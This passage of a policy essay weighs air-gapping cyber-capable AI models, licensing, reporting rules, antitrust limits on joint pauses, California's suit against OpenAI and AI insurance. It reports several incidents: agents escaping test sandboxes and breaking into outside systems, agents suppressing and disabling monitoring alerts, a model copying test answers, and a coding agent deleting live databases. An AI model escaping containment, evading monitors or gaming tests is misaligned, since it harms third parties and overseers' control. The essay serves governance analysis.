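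As with the Korean circuit board, a buyer can't reliably tell from the finished model whether its developer used the live web to train it. A trade rule based on training methods would need inspectors inside the developer, or staff willing to report what they saw.

### Products

For products, by contrast, the conditions are against a reversal. Stored pages are a poor substitute for live access, and users, toolmakers and developers would all be worse off without it. Withdrawing access from products completely would closely resemble the cookie plan, except that no single company controls the decision.

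A narrower reversal has better precedents. Mail servers stopped relaying email for strangers but still relay it for their own users. The equivalent for AI would be to keep live access but end its riskiest forms, such as agents that act on websites without identifying themselves or that combine private data with untrusted pages. People who wanted an unrestricted agent would probably move to whichever developer or downloadable model still offered one, as spammers moved to web proxies when relays closed.

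Developers could phase out agents' riskiest permissions the way browser makers phased out Flash. Browser makers first turned Flash off by default, then made users ask for it, and removed it once few people still asked. But sites left Flash because its replacement was at least as good, and no restricted agent can yet do everything an open one can.

Adobe could also switch off its player because it owned the player, but nobody can switch off every copy of an open-weight model. Downloaded copies would keep working even if companies withdrew every commercial product, and running them doesn't require chlorine, a factory or a supplier who might refuse to sell.

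DuPont's role in the CFC phase-out suggests that some AI companies might profit from limits. A rule that favoured stored pages would help Google and Microsoft, which already keep large indexes of the web for their search engines, and would hurt a start-up that had none. Regulators could then gain the support of two powerful companies. The rule would also invite the complaint that rival advertisers made about Google's cookie plan, and competition authorities would have good reason to take it seriously.

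Trade pressure like that used under the Montreal Protocol could influence foreign developers that sell AI services in large markets, because it is much easier to observe what a product connects to than how its maker trained it. It would do little to control the spread of model files, which can cross borders without passing through customs.

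## Rules that would cut or limit the connection

Trade pressure works only if governments have agreed on a rule to enforce. The most prominent proposal for such a rule came on 13 October 2026, when several hundred scientists published an open letter about cyber-capable models, which can hack into computer systems without expert help. Four days earlier, Anthropic had restricted live internet access across its internal evaluations.

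### What the scientists asked for

The news agency dpa-AFX counted 463 signatories from 34 countries. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who did much of the early work on the technology behind today's AI, and the cryptographer Ron Rivest, according to Infobae's *Más de 400 científicos acusaron a los laboratorios de IA de negligencia* (2026). By 19 October the list had 499 names, according to InfoCom's *Έκκληση επιστημόνων για απομόνωση μοντέλων AI μετά τις παραβιάσεις σε δοκιμές* (2026).

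They made three recommendations:

1. Organisations "developing, deploying, and testing" cyber-capable models should adopt high-assurance containment immediately and should "initially default to air gapping".
2. An international body, set up with advice from governments and from experts in AI and cybersecurity, should standardise ways of containing models that allow them more outside access than an air gap does, such as an internet connection. It should also keep a record of containment failures.
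3. Organisations must report security incidents involving a containment failure to that body, and the reports should eventually become public.

The signatories want the air gap to be temporary. Besides "initially", they wrote "in the short term", according to Global News' *AI hacking will be more common if changes aren't made, scientists warn*, and one of the new body's jobs would be to work out how to reconnect models safely. For models that stay connected, they see the range of permitted actions as the critical issue, InfoCom reports, and want developers to set that range taking into account how poorly anyone can predict what a model will do.

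The signatories were less clear about whether the air gap should cover products. A company that sells a chatbot is "deploying" a model, so on a literal reading the air gap would apply to ChatGPT. NDTV's *Experts Urge "Immediate Changes" To Prevent Rogue AI* shows that AFP's reporters took it to apply during testing. On AFP's reading, the signatories were asking other developers to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic, and asking OpenAI to close the few outside links that its training environment still had. On the literal reading, developers would have to take their best public models off the live web, because those models are probably cyber-capable already. The security researcher Eric Rescorla wrote in July, in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, that existing models could mount sophisticated attacks (Rescorla, 2026). The signatories cited failures of badly isolated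 test environments, which favours AFP's reading, but a legislator who copied their wording would have to choose between the two readings.

### Yann LeCun: bad sandboxes, preventable accidents

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, didn't sign the letter. He had commented on the incidents twelve days before it. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, quotes him as saying that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" in sandboxes that were "leaky and horribly designed". He called the incidents "totally preventable".

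The signatories agree with much of this. According to *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI*, they described the incidents as "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices" and thought that stronger sandboxes could have prevented them. But if the sandboxes leak, the sensible response is to disconnect the systems from the network while the sandboxes are fixed. LeCun's diagnosis therefore supports a temporary air gap at least as well as it supports leaving the systems connected.

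His claim that the agents did exactly what they were asked is harder to defend. It fits Anthropic's hacking exercises fairly well, but not the October cases or the UK institute's test, in which Claude misused connections it was allowed to have.

Even if such break-ins are preventable, developers may not prevent the next one. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have all disclosed a break-in by one of their models. *AISN #78*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, an American research group, estimates that it will probably take years to strengthen computer security enough for robust containment. If that is right, LeCun's solution is correct but doesn't address what to do in the meantime.

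LeCun has a better argument about who would benefit. *Yann LeCun contro il CEO di Anthropic Dario Amodei* (De Agostini, 2026) reports that he worries more about regulatory capture, in which dominant companies shape the rules to keep smaller rivals out, than about human extinction. He now runs a smaller AI company, but that doesn't make the worry wrong. Having a regulator test each company's containment could be expensive, and OpenAI can afford to spend millions of dollars attacking its own barriers, while a start-up can't. An air gap is simpler, though a start-up would still need a stored copy of the web to train on. LeCun's concern is therefore a reason to favor a high threshold and a plain rule.

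LeCun told reporters in Seoul on 12 October that, with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building a jet (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). The comparison supports the signatories' case more than his, because aircraft makers need a regulator's certificate before they can sell a new type of jet, and airlines have to report serious incidents.

### Henna Virkkunen: Europe has the powers already

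Virkkunen, who is in charge of technology policy at the European Commission, the EU's executive, takes nearly the opposite view. She thinks the EU's AI Act is enough to deal with rogue AI systems, according to The News International's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists* (2026). In Arab48's Arabic-language news report *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), she argues that the Act's rules cover a model's whole life cycle.

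Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, get access to models for testing, order corrections and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). For a company with a turnover of $30 billion, 3% would be $900 million.

It is disputed whether the powers cover a training run. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led its negotiations on the Act, argue that current rules don't apply to research, testing or development, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*. The Commission replies that it can act from the testing phase onwards if a provider loses control of a model in a way that affects the EU's internal market. Even if the Commission is right, it could act only after control was lost, whereas an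 air gap is meant to prevent that loss.

The Commission's questions are the best evidence that the present system falls short. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November, roughly four months after the first disclosure, the Commission was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been and which had affected the EU. The registry that the scientists proposed would have contained at least some of this information.

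The AI Office, which enforces the rules, has about 125 staff, and American export controls delayed its testing of Anthropic's Mythos by months. Virkkunen has also moved somewhat closer to the signatories' position. According to Uuk, she has warned that such incidents are often international and likely to recur, and is seeking a global agreement through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations.

### Whether to connect, and how

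Rules can forbid the connection, as a ban on connecting models above some level of ability would, or allow it under certain conditions, as required defaults for agents would. A licence does both, since it bars a developer from connecting a model until the developer has met the conditions. Reporting does neither directly, but without it regulators can't tell if the other rules are working.

| Rule | Whom it binds | What triggers it | How an inspector checks | Likeliest way round |
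|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban above a capability threshold | Developers and outside testers | A score on hacking tests | Reruns the tests, then examines the network | Test the model weakly so it scores low |
| Licence for tested containment | Developers that want live access for a model above the threshold | A plan to connect it | Tries to break out of the environment | Change the environment after the test |
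| Required defaults and permissions | Companies selling agents | Sale to customers in the country | Buys the product and tries it | Persuade users to turn the limits off |
| Incident reporting | Developers, testers, perhaps business users | A model reaches a system it had no permission to enter | Compares reports with logs, victims and staff | Avoid looking for incidents |

### A ban above a threshold

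Lawmakers have mostly set thresholds by training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) explains why training compute is a poor guide to what a model can do. An ability that takes 10²⁶ operations of training when the model answers in one pass might take only 10²⁴, well under the EU's threshold, if the developer lets the model reason for longer or try many times.

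Hacking tests measure the danger more directly. ExploitGym, the test that OpenAI was running when its models broke into Hugging Face, asks agents to turn 898 real software vulnerabilities into working attacks, according to InfoCom. A law could disconnect any model that succeeded on at least half of them, but the score would depend heavily on how the developer ran the test. If a model had a 10% chance of exploiting each vulnerability on any one try, and the tries were independent, it would score about 10% with one try per vulnerability and about 88% with 20 (1 − 0.9²⁰). A developer that wanted to stay connected would report the single-try score. A workable rule has to fix the number of tries and the tools, and let an inspector rerun the test.

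Once a model crosses the threshold, someone has to check that it is offline. An inspector can check a physical air gap by looking for cables and radio equipment, but if the gap exists only in network settings, an engineer can undo it after the inspection. Developers would prefer to rely on network settings because physical separation costs more, even though settings are harder to verify.

A ban would also disconnect some models that protect people. OpenAI's open letter *A call for collective action on cyber defense* (August 2026) argues that AI already gives defenders new ways to fix weaknesses that have built up over years, and that the time to do so is limited. An air gap would not stop all of this work, because a model can examine a copy of a program offline. OpenAI's agents found the Brotli flaw while attacking isolated copies of the company's systems. But an air-gapped model can't monitor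 a hospital's live network. A ban that covered products would need an exemption for defensive work, and some companies would then describe their work as defensive to qualify.

### A licence for tested containment

Under a licence, a developer could connect a cyber-capable model after showing that its containment works. The scientists' plan would lead to roughly this system once their international body had written its standards. The licence system resembles the graded containment levels that biologists adopted after Asilomar.

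Containment is hard to test well enough. If an inspector makes 1,000 independent attempts to break out and none succeeds, the true escape rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. This follows from the statistical rule of three, which puts the upper limit at about 3/*n* after *n* trials with no failures. At a rate of 0.3%, about 420 of the 141,006 test runs that Anthropic searched in July would have ended in an escape. To be confident of fewer than one escape in that many runs, the inspector would need about 423,000 attempts without an escape.

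Real attempts aren't independent, and a skilled attacker learns more from a hundred careful attempts than from a hundred thousand careless ones. An inspector would do better to study the design, attack its weakest points and check that the alarms work. In OpenAI's September case the alarm went off on time but the shutdown failed, so a licence should also require a test of the whole process, including the person who has to act on the alert.

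A licence also has to cover outside testers. A contractor built the exercises from which Claude reached real companies, so a rule that covered only Anthropic's own buildings would not have applied to them.

The easiest way for a developer to evade a licence is to pass the inspection and then change something. Training environments change constantly, and each new tool or package could open a route out. A regulator could respond by requiring automatic records of every change to the network and by repeating inspections without notice. The EU isn't currently equipped to do this. The campaign groups behind an open letter that Uuk describes point out that the AI Act's most demanding obligations rely on providers' own declarations, and want the EU to build the capacity to verify them.

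Ansari rated 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or enforcing rules on models in use, and found that 15 already use technology that major providers run commercially. But this held only where the company running the model cooperates and the user is at most moderately skilled. The ratings are mostly one person's judgement. A second rater scored seven of the 20 and gave the same rating on five.

### Required defaults and permissions

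Rules on product defaults might require a network allowlist for coding agents, a single approval of the whole plan before an agent spends money, or a cap on spending. Officials can check these defaults more easily than anything inside a laboratory, because they can buy the product and use it. They also wouldn't have to read customers' conversations, a problem that Ansari raises about monitoring the requests people send to models.

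An inspector needs something to compare the agent's behaviour with. Nannini and Smith (2026) argue in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that a provider's first task is a complete inventory of the agent's external actions, the data it moves, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. For the agent that arranged Nadia's dishwasher repair, the inventory would list the four changes it made, and the people affected would include the caretaker and the repair firm's staff. The inspector could run the agent on a hundred household errands and look for anything missing from the inventory.

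That works for an agent with fixed tools. Nobody can list in advance every site that a general browser agent might use, so the rule would have to name kinds of action, such as payments above a certain sum, messages to strangers or deletions. Nannini and Smith conclude that an agent in the EU's high-risk class can't currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace.

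Companies could get round a required default by asking users to switch it off. Claude Code's users approved more than nine in ten of its permission prompts, so most users would probably agree. Lawmakers could make each exception expire at the end of the task, so that users could still choose but one careless click wouldn't remove the limit for years.

A company could also split an agent into parts, so that one reads the email, another sends the messages and neither looks risky alone. To prevent this kind of circumvention in a related area, the Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk AI treat linked systems that serve one high-risk purpose as a single system, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*.

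### Reporting containment failures

Reporting is the least burdensome requirement, and OpenAI and Anthropic already do some of it voluntarily. The definition of an incident matters more than the deadline. If developers had to report only serious harm, OpenAI's September case wouldn't qualify, though other developers would want to know why the shutdown failed. A better rule would cover any case in which a model reaches a system it had no permission to enter, whether or not it does damage.

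Requiring companies to report what they know also gives them a reason not to look. Anthropic found its own cases only by going back through old records. The rule therefore also needs to require companies to keep records of what their models do and search them regularly.

Outsiders can catch some of what a developer misses or hides. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, detected activity by OpenAI's agents on its sites, according to Infobae. Global News reports that a San Francisco laboratory that tracks AI activity identified the website of Library and Archives Canada as the target of an agent's failed attack. But some of Claude's victims noticed nothing, so regulators can't rely on victims to detect attacks.

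Employees may be a better source. Infobae cites a report by the Spanish newspaper elDiario.es that OpenAI staff had warned management about dangerous behaviour by the company's agents before the Hugging Face attack, and that the company carried on to avoid delaying its commercial plans. If the report is accurate, legal protection for staff who contact a regulator would be among the strongest checks. Regulators would also have to be lenient with companies that report promptly, because a company that expects a fine for every report will report less.

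### What present rules require

The EU has gone furthest, but its rules deal almost entirely with how AI systems are connected rather than whether they may be. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that agents aren't a separate category, but that the Act's definitions of AI systems and general-purpose models are broad enough to cover them. According to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), an agent's legal treatment depends on factors such as its purpose, field of use and supplier, not on whether its design is "agentic". Giving a chatbot a live browser therefore doesn't by itself move it into a stricter class.

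Connection matters more for the underlying model. The Commission says a model's autonomy or use of tools can decide whether it is classed as a systemic risk. Developers of such models have to assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattack. A voluntary Code of Practice, signed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French company Mistral, sets out how to do this. It counts access to tools among the sources of risk, lists sandboxes among the protections against a model copying itself elsewhere, and gives companies five days to make a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach. It doesn't call for keeping any model offline.

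Stricter duties for high-risk systems, including human oversight, start in December 2027 for uses such as hiring and in August 2028 for safety components in regulated products. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) finds that agents don't necessarily count as high-risk. Nadia's agent almost certainly wouldn't, but one that screened job applicants probably would.

In the United States, no federal law specifically governs these models, and the Trump administration opposes binding rules that could slow innovation, AFP reports. Some states have passed their own laws. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026 and covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The largest must publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including risks from using their own models internally. Covered developers must report a "critical safety incident"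 to the state within 15 days. Such incidents include loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A break-in at another company that injured nobody might not count. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents.

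The main national commitment is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed in September 2026. It is voluntary and has no formal enforcement mechanism. On 3 December, according to Reuters, the White House said the companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Those standards are the next chance to include containment in an American commitment. Auditors could then check compliance, though a company that failed would face embarrassment but no legal penalty.

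China's main regulation on generative AI, from 2023, applies to services offered to the public. It exempts organisations that develop the technology without offering it to the public, so it doesn't cover a training run. Singapore's voluntary framework for agents, published in January 2026, advises organisations to limit the tools and data an agent can reach and to require a person's approval at important points.

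None of these rules sets a point at which a developer must disconnect a model. Adopting the scientists' air gap would therefore add a new kind of obligation to existing law.

### Defining "cyber-capable"

Legislators will find it hard to decide which models that obligation should cover. A threshold low enough to include today's best public models would take live search away from ordinary chatbots. A threshold high enough to exempt them would have missed GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that broke into Hugging Face, because it was already on sale. InfoCom reports that it escaped alongside a stronger, unreleased model.

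Measuring the model differently in each setting would probably solve this problem. During training and testing, the rule would measure what the model can do without safeguards, since these may be unfinished or deliberately switched off, as they were in July. In a product, it would measure how much hacking a determined customer can get out of the model with the safeguards on. The same model could then exceed the limit during testing but not as a product. The product test would have to include people trying hard to defeat the safeguards, and the developer would have to repeat it when somebody published a new way of doing so.

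### Defining "live access"

The security risk of "live" web access comes from the requests a model sends to outside sites, not from how fresh the pages are. If a developer stores a copy of the web and refreshes it every ten minutes, the model sees nearly current pages without sending anything to an outside site. If the model instead opens a real web page that nobody has edited since 2009, the address it requests could carry a stolen password out.

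A definition could instead count a model as connected if anything it produces can reach an outside computer while the model is running. That would permit the ten-minute copy and restrict the 2009 page. It would also cover the logging and authentication links that OpenAI kept.

If the developer lets the model choose which pages to refresh, the model could signal to a site's owner through its choices, so the refresh schedule has to be independent of the model's requests. A researcher who copies a model's commands into an internet-connected computer also carries its output outside. A technical definition can't settle this old problem of the human gatekeeper, but the rule could at least require the developer to record what the researcher ran.

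### Models that anyone can connect

All of these rules are hardest to apply to open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. A developer can train such a model behind an air gap, but after releasing it cannot control what people connect it to.

Arab48 reports that releasing a model under an open licence doesn't exempt its developer from the EU's systemic-risk duties. These duties give regulators some influence before release but very little afterwards, when they would have to regulate whoever connects the model. *Mind The Gap* (2026) describes a company that uses LangChain, free software that hobbyists were using in 2023, to give an open-weight model access to a live database. This fundamentally changes what the system can do, although the company trained nothing. A law could treat a hospital or bank that did this as the supplier of a new system, with a supplier's duties,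 but it would not stop a criminal working from home.

Safeguards built into the model won't hold up well either. Ansari finds that fine-tuning, meaning further training by the new owner, removes them, while controls in the surrounding platform can survive. Large models need expensive hardware that most people rent, so cloud companies could check who their customers are, as banks do. Ansari reviews such proposals but warns that developers can now compress capable models enough to run on consumer machines, where no cloud company is involved.

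The remaining point at which a rule could apply is the decision to release a model. *Beyond the binary*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, proposes tiers in which a model's demonstrated safety and risk of misuse determine how openly its developer may share it. Applied to connection, this would mean testing the model before release as its worst user would set it up, with the safeguards removed and a browser, a shell and the live internet added. If it crossed the cyber-capable line, the developer would keep the weights private. This would turn a rule about connecting models into a rule about publishing them, which is a much larger demand. It would fall on university researchers and small companies that rely on open models, and LeCun's warning about dominant firms would apply more strongly.

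Without such a limit, a threshold on commercial products mainly gives people more time to prepare. If open-weight models reach the threshold nine months after the best closed ones, disconnecting the closed ones gives everybody else nine months to repair their software. That could help a lot if they use the time, but afterward the ban mostly puts the companies that obey it at a disadvantage.

Rules for training and testing don't weaken in this way. A developer's model can break into a hospital during a test regardless of what other people have downloaded, and keeping the model offline prevents that break-in.

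### Developers outside the rule

A country can regulate products sold to its residents even when the developer is abroad. The Polish outlet TVN24 reported in *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją. "Istnieje ryzyko* that the European Commission sent safety questions to about ten companies with the most advanced models, including firms in China. The Commission can fine a foreign company or remove its model from the European market. But an unnamed EU official told AFP that the bloc might think twice before using its full powers against American firms, because Europe relies on their technology.

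Training is much harder to govern from abroad. InfoCom reports that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, got around the limits of a sandbox and copied test answers from GitHub, so the problem extends beyond America. Neither the EU nor the US can send inspectors to a computing cluster in China without China's agreement, and enforcement is even harder if a government runs the model itself. Ansari found no adequate mechanism against a highly capable state.

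An international body would help where governments want the same thing. Sharing incident reports is a promising first step, because a country can explain how a model escaped without revealing how it was built. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, has discussed with his G7 counterparts a "technology stability board" that would evaluate AI models, according to Global News. China isn't in the G7, so a board started by the group could test American models if the American government allowed it, but would need a separate agreement to test Chinese ones.

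## Restraint without a mandate: agreements, lawsuits, customers and websites

Governments could take years to set up an international body. In the meantime, others can change developers' incentives to connect their models. Rival developers can agree to hold back, courts can make developers pay for harm to third parties, customers can refuse risky products, and website owners can block AI agents.

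### What a joint limit on live access would need

An agreement would help most when each developer would stay offline if it trusted the others to do the same, as Ash and Birch would when incidents cost them between 3 and 5. Suppose OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to keep models in training off the live web. They would have to settle whether "live" includes OpenAI's logging links, which models the agreement covers, who may inspect each company's network, what happens to a company that cheats, and how the agreement can end. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes Anthropic's view that a credible pause has to specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates". Anthropic was discussing a pause in all development of the most advanced models, a much bigger step than taking training offline, but a limit on live access raises the same questions.

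In the United States, these terms could be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms, a test called the rule of reason. But they condemn a few kinds of agreement outright ("per se"), without considering any justification, and an agreement between competitors to limit output is a standard example. Felstead points out that the commitment, verification and penalties that would make a pause work would also prove to a court that the competitors had an agreement.

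The legal risk depends on the design. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which developers stop work on any model that fails a test for dangerous abilities, and others then pause similar models. If each company decides for itself whether to stop, the risk is small because there is no agreement. A formal pact carries the most risk. In a middle version, each company signs its own contract with a shared auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses. This is easier to defend than a pact, although one company's failed test would still hold up another company's product.

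A court might not accept safety as a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended their ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would make their work dangerous. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because Congress had already decided in favour of competition.

Under antitrust law, an agreement to train offline is probably safer than a pause, because it limits how companies build models rather than what they sell. A plaintiff could still point out that OpenAI's new security requirements have slowed its releases. An agreement about products would be much riskier. If the large developers all promised that their agents wouldn't act in users' accounts, customers would get less for their money and couldn't switch to a rival that offered more. Antitrust law is therefore most likely to block agreements on products, which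 is also where competition makes it hardest for one company to hold back alone.

### The September lawsuit and the waiver

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling on AI companies to slow down. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI publicly agreed the same day. Six days later four paying subscribers sued all four companies in a federal court in California, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). They allege that the exchange was an illegal agreement and that slower progress makes their subscriptions worth less. They want to represent other subscribers nationwide.

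The plaintiffs object to developers coordinating a slowdown, not to a company slowing down by itself, according to Hindustan Times' *'Violates antitrust laws': Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, Google face lawsuit*. They argue that the coordination began in July, when senior employees of several developers signed a statement about competitive pressure "not to unilaterally slow". This seems to be weak evidence of a binding agreement. Several executives endorsed the same idea in public, but none promised any particular action, and since 2007 the Supreme Court has required more than parallel behaviour to support a claim of conspiracy.

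Even a weak lawsuit can deter companies, because antitrust plaintiffs who win receive triple damages. If a court found that an illegal slowdown had cost 20 million subscribers $1 each a month for a year, the loss would be $240 million and the award $720 million. State attorneys general can also sue, regardless of what federal regulators decide. Felstead thinks Anthropic's lawyers might have good reason to advise against a coordinated pause unless the law changes.

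Amodei had anticipated the problem. In his essay, he asked the US government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" and said officials would not have to attend them. Altman replied that companies could start without waiting for an exemption. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*.

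Antitrust officials mostly disliked the idea of a waiver. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies request both regulation and an exemption, because the combination could protect them from new competitors. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, made a similar objection. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argued that genuine safety work needs no exemption because the law doesn't forbid it, and that the division's current head, Stanley Woodward, offered to meet any developer with a concern. The Indian Express reported that antitrust experts also criticised the proposal, saying existing legal doctrines already allow companies to coordinate to prevent a catastrophe. The debate continued in November,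 when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked contributors to *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether such cooperation fits within existing law or needs clearer guidance from regulators.

Woodward also pointed to a 2014 statement in which the two federal antitrust agencies said that companies could generally share technical information about cyber threats. Under that statement, OpenAI could probably tell Anthropic which flaw its agents had used to escape. Mondaq's article says the statement doesn't settle whether companies may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases. A promise to keep training offline falls somewhere between sharing threat information and coordinating development. Companies can already describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask whether the department would challenge it. A favourable answer would help, but it wouldn't stop private plaintiffs or state attorneys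 general from suing.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which covers some joint research, also offers only partial protection, according to *AI Pacing Agreements*, the law firm Holland & Knight's advice to companies. The firm adds that companies would have to consider trade secrets, export controls and their duties to shareholders.

It is hard to tell how much antitrust law has held developers back. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, but only publicly released ones. A comment to regulators by ICLE, a law and economics research group, cites an earlier article suggesting that antitrust fears may explain that limit. But a company has a commercial reason to keep an unreleased model from its main rival.

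A pact also seems unnecessary for limiting live access during training, because both companies cut it without one. Felstead argues that a developer that pauses alone achieves little, since its rivals overtake it. That is a good argument about halting development, but a developer that trains on saved pages can keep developing. Each company could therefore publish its own policy and have an independent evaluator check compliance, without promising its rivals anything. This would provide much of the reassurance of an agreement at far less legal risk. Congress could remove the remaining risk by making the limit compulsory, because companies that obey a statute aren't conspiring.

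### California v. OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes two claims. Under the state's Unfair Competition Law, Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled people about the safety of its development and testing, and let agents into other organisations' systems without permission. He also claims public nuisance, which covers harm to a whole community or a large number of people. He argues that the danger unsafe testing poses to businesses, public bodies and internet users outweighs its social value.

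Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The figure comes from OpenAI, which told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. These weren't 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The complaint also covers models that OpenAI's own staff were using. Bonta noted that OpenAI had reported in October that internal agents could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

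OpenAI answered that the state was singling it out for a problem that every major AI developer has found. This is a fair complaint about whom the state chose to sue, since other developers have disclosed similar incidents. It is a weaker answer to the accusation that OpenAI could have foreseen the attack because it tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment with exploitable flaws. If OpenAI staff warned management before July, as the Spanish press reported, the warnings would help Bonta's case.

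The size of the penalties depends on how the court counts violations. Bonta wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, each defendant would pay $200,000, a tiny sum for OpenAI. But California courts have sometimes counted violations by the number of people a company misled, and a million misled Californians would raise each defendant's penalty to $2.5 billion. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct.

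The court order sought in California's lawsuit against OpenAI could matter more than the money. According to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026), the suit would force OpenAI to monitor its models and secure its testing environments. No American legislature has imposed such requirements on all AI companies. By mid-November the case was still at the stage of allegations, and no court had ruled on either claim.

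Lawsuits can make developers count harm to others that they would otherwise ignore. Suppose Ash's incidents cost it 2 and do another 2 of damage to other people. Without liability, Ash connects regardless of what Birch does. If a court makes Ash pay for the damage to others as well, its cost rises to 4 and it would rather stay isolated, provided it expects Birch to do so too. The effect depends on the chance of losing in court. If Ash thinks it will have to pay only one time in ten, the expected added cost is 0.2, which is too little to change its decision.

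Suing also has a drawback. Bonta built part of the case from incidents OpenAI had reported and research it had published, and some lawyers for other developers will respond by advising their clients to write less down. Courts and regulators could counter this by treating early disclosure as a reason for lighter penalties.

More cases may follow. A group of 15 states has demanded that OpenAI explain the July incident, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. At least eight states were already suing OpenAI over harm from ChatGPT's conversations, but those suits don't depend on whether the model was online.

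### What insurers will pay for

Liability changes a company's behaviour less if an insurer pays the claims. Until recently many businesses could assume that their ordinary policies covered AI mistakes because the wording didn't mention AI. In January 2026 the body that drafts standard wording for much of the American market issued forms that let insurers exclude generative AI from general liability policies, which cover injuries and damage to outsiders, according to the National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight*. AI Central's *The coverage gap* reports that three large insurers, AIG, WR Berkley and Great American, asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from corporate liability policies, though AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusions immediately.

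Insurers that cover cyberattacks, by contrast, now often include AI explicitly. But Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) warns that a $5 million policy might pay only $500,000 on an AI claim, and that these policies are written for losses caused by an intruder. In April 2026 a coding agent at the software company PocketOS deleted the company's live databases and their backups in nine seconds. The most recent surviving copy was three months old. The agent used a valid digital key with too many permissions. Because nobody had broken in, a cyber policy might not apply.

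The more an agent can do by itself, the less likely such a policy is to pay. A company that moves from a chatbot that searches to an agent that can freely use the company's accounts may therefore lose its insurance cover when it needs it most.

Insurers' biggest worry is that many customers will make a claim at once. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 companies, each with a 1% chance a year of losing $100,000 to an agent's mistake. If the mistakes are independent, the insurer can expect about 100 claims a year, costing $10 million, and the total won't vary much. If instead all 10,000 companies use the same model, and there is a 1% chance each year of a fault that hits them all, the average yearly cost is still $10 million, but the insurer owes $1 billion in a year when the fault occurs. An executive at the insurance broker Aon has said that the industry could absorb a single loss of $400 million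 but not 10,000 linked claims. Some insurers already exclude failures that affect many customers at once.

Specialist insurers do sell cover for AI, and they inspect what they insure. According to Newsmax's *Who Covers AI Business Blunders?* (2026), Armilla tests a model for weaknesses and reviews the client's risk management before agreeing to a policy, and it does not cover medical diagnosis or mental health. The German company Munich Re covers both businesses that design models and businesses that use them.

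An insurer that inspects an agent could also charge less if the agent's credentials expire quickly, if it can contact only listed sites, or if it can't spend more than a fixed sum. These limits suit insurance because they are easy to check and reduce the largest possible loss. Setting the discount is harder, because insurers have only a few years of claims to learn from. This pressure would fall almost entirely on products, since the buyers are mostly businesses that use agents.

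### Could developers insure each other?

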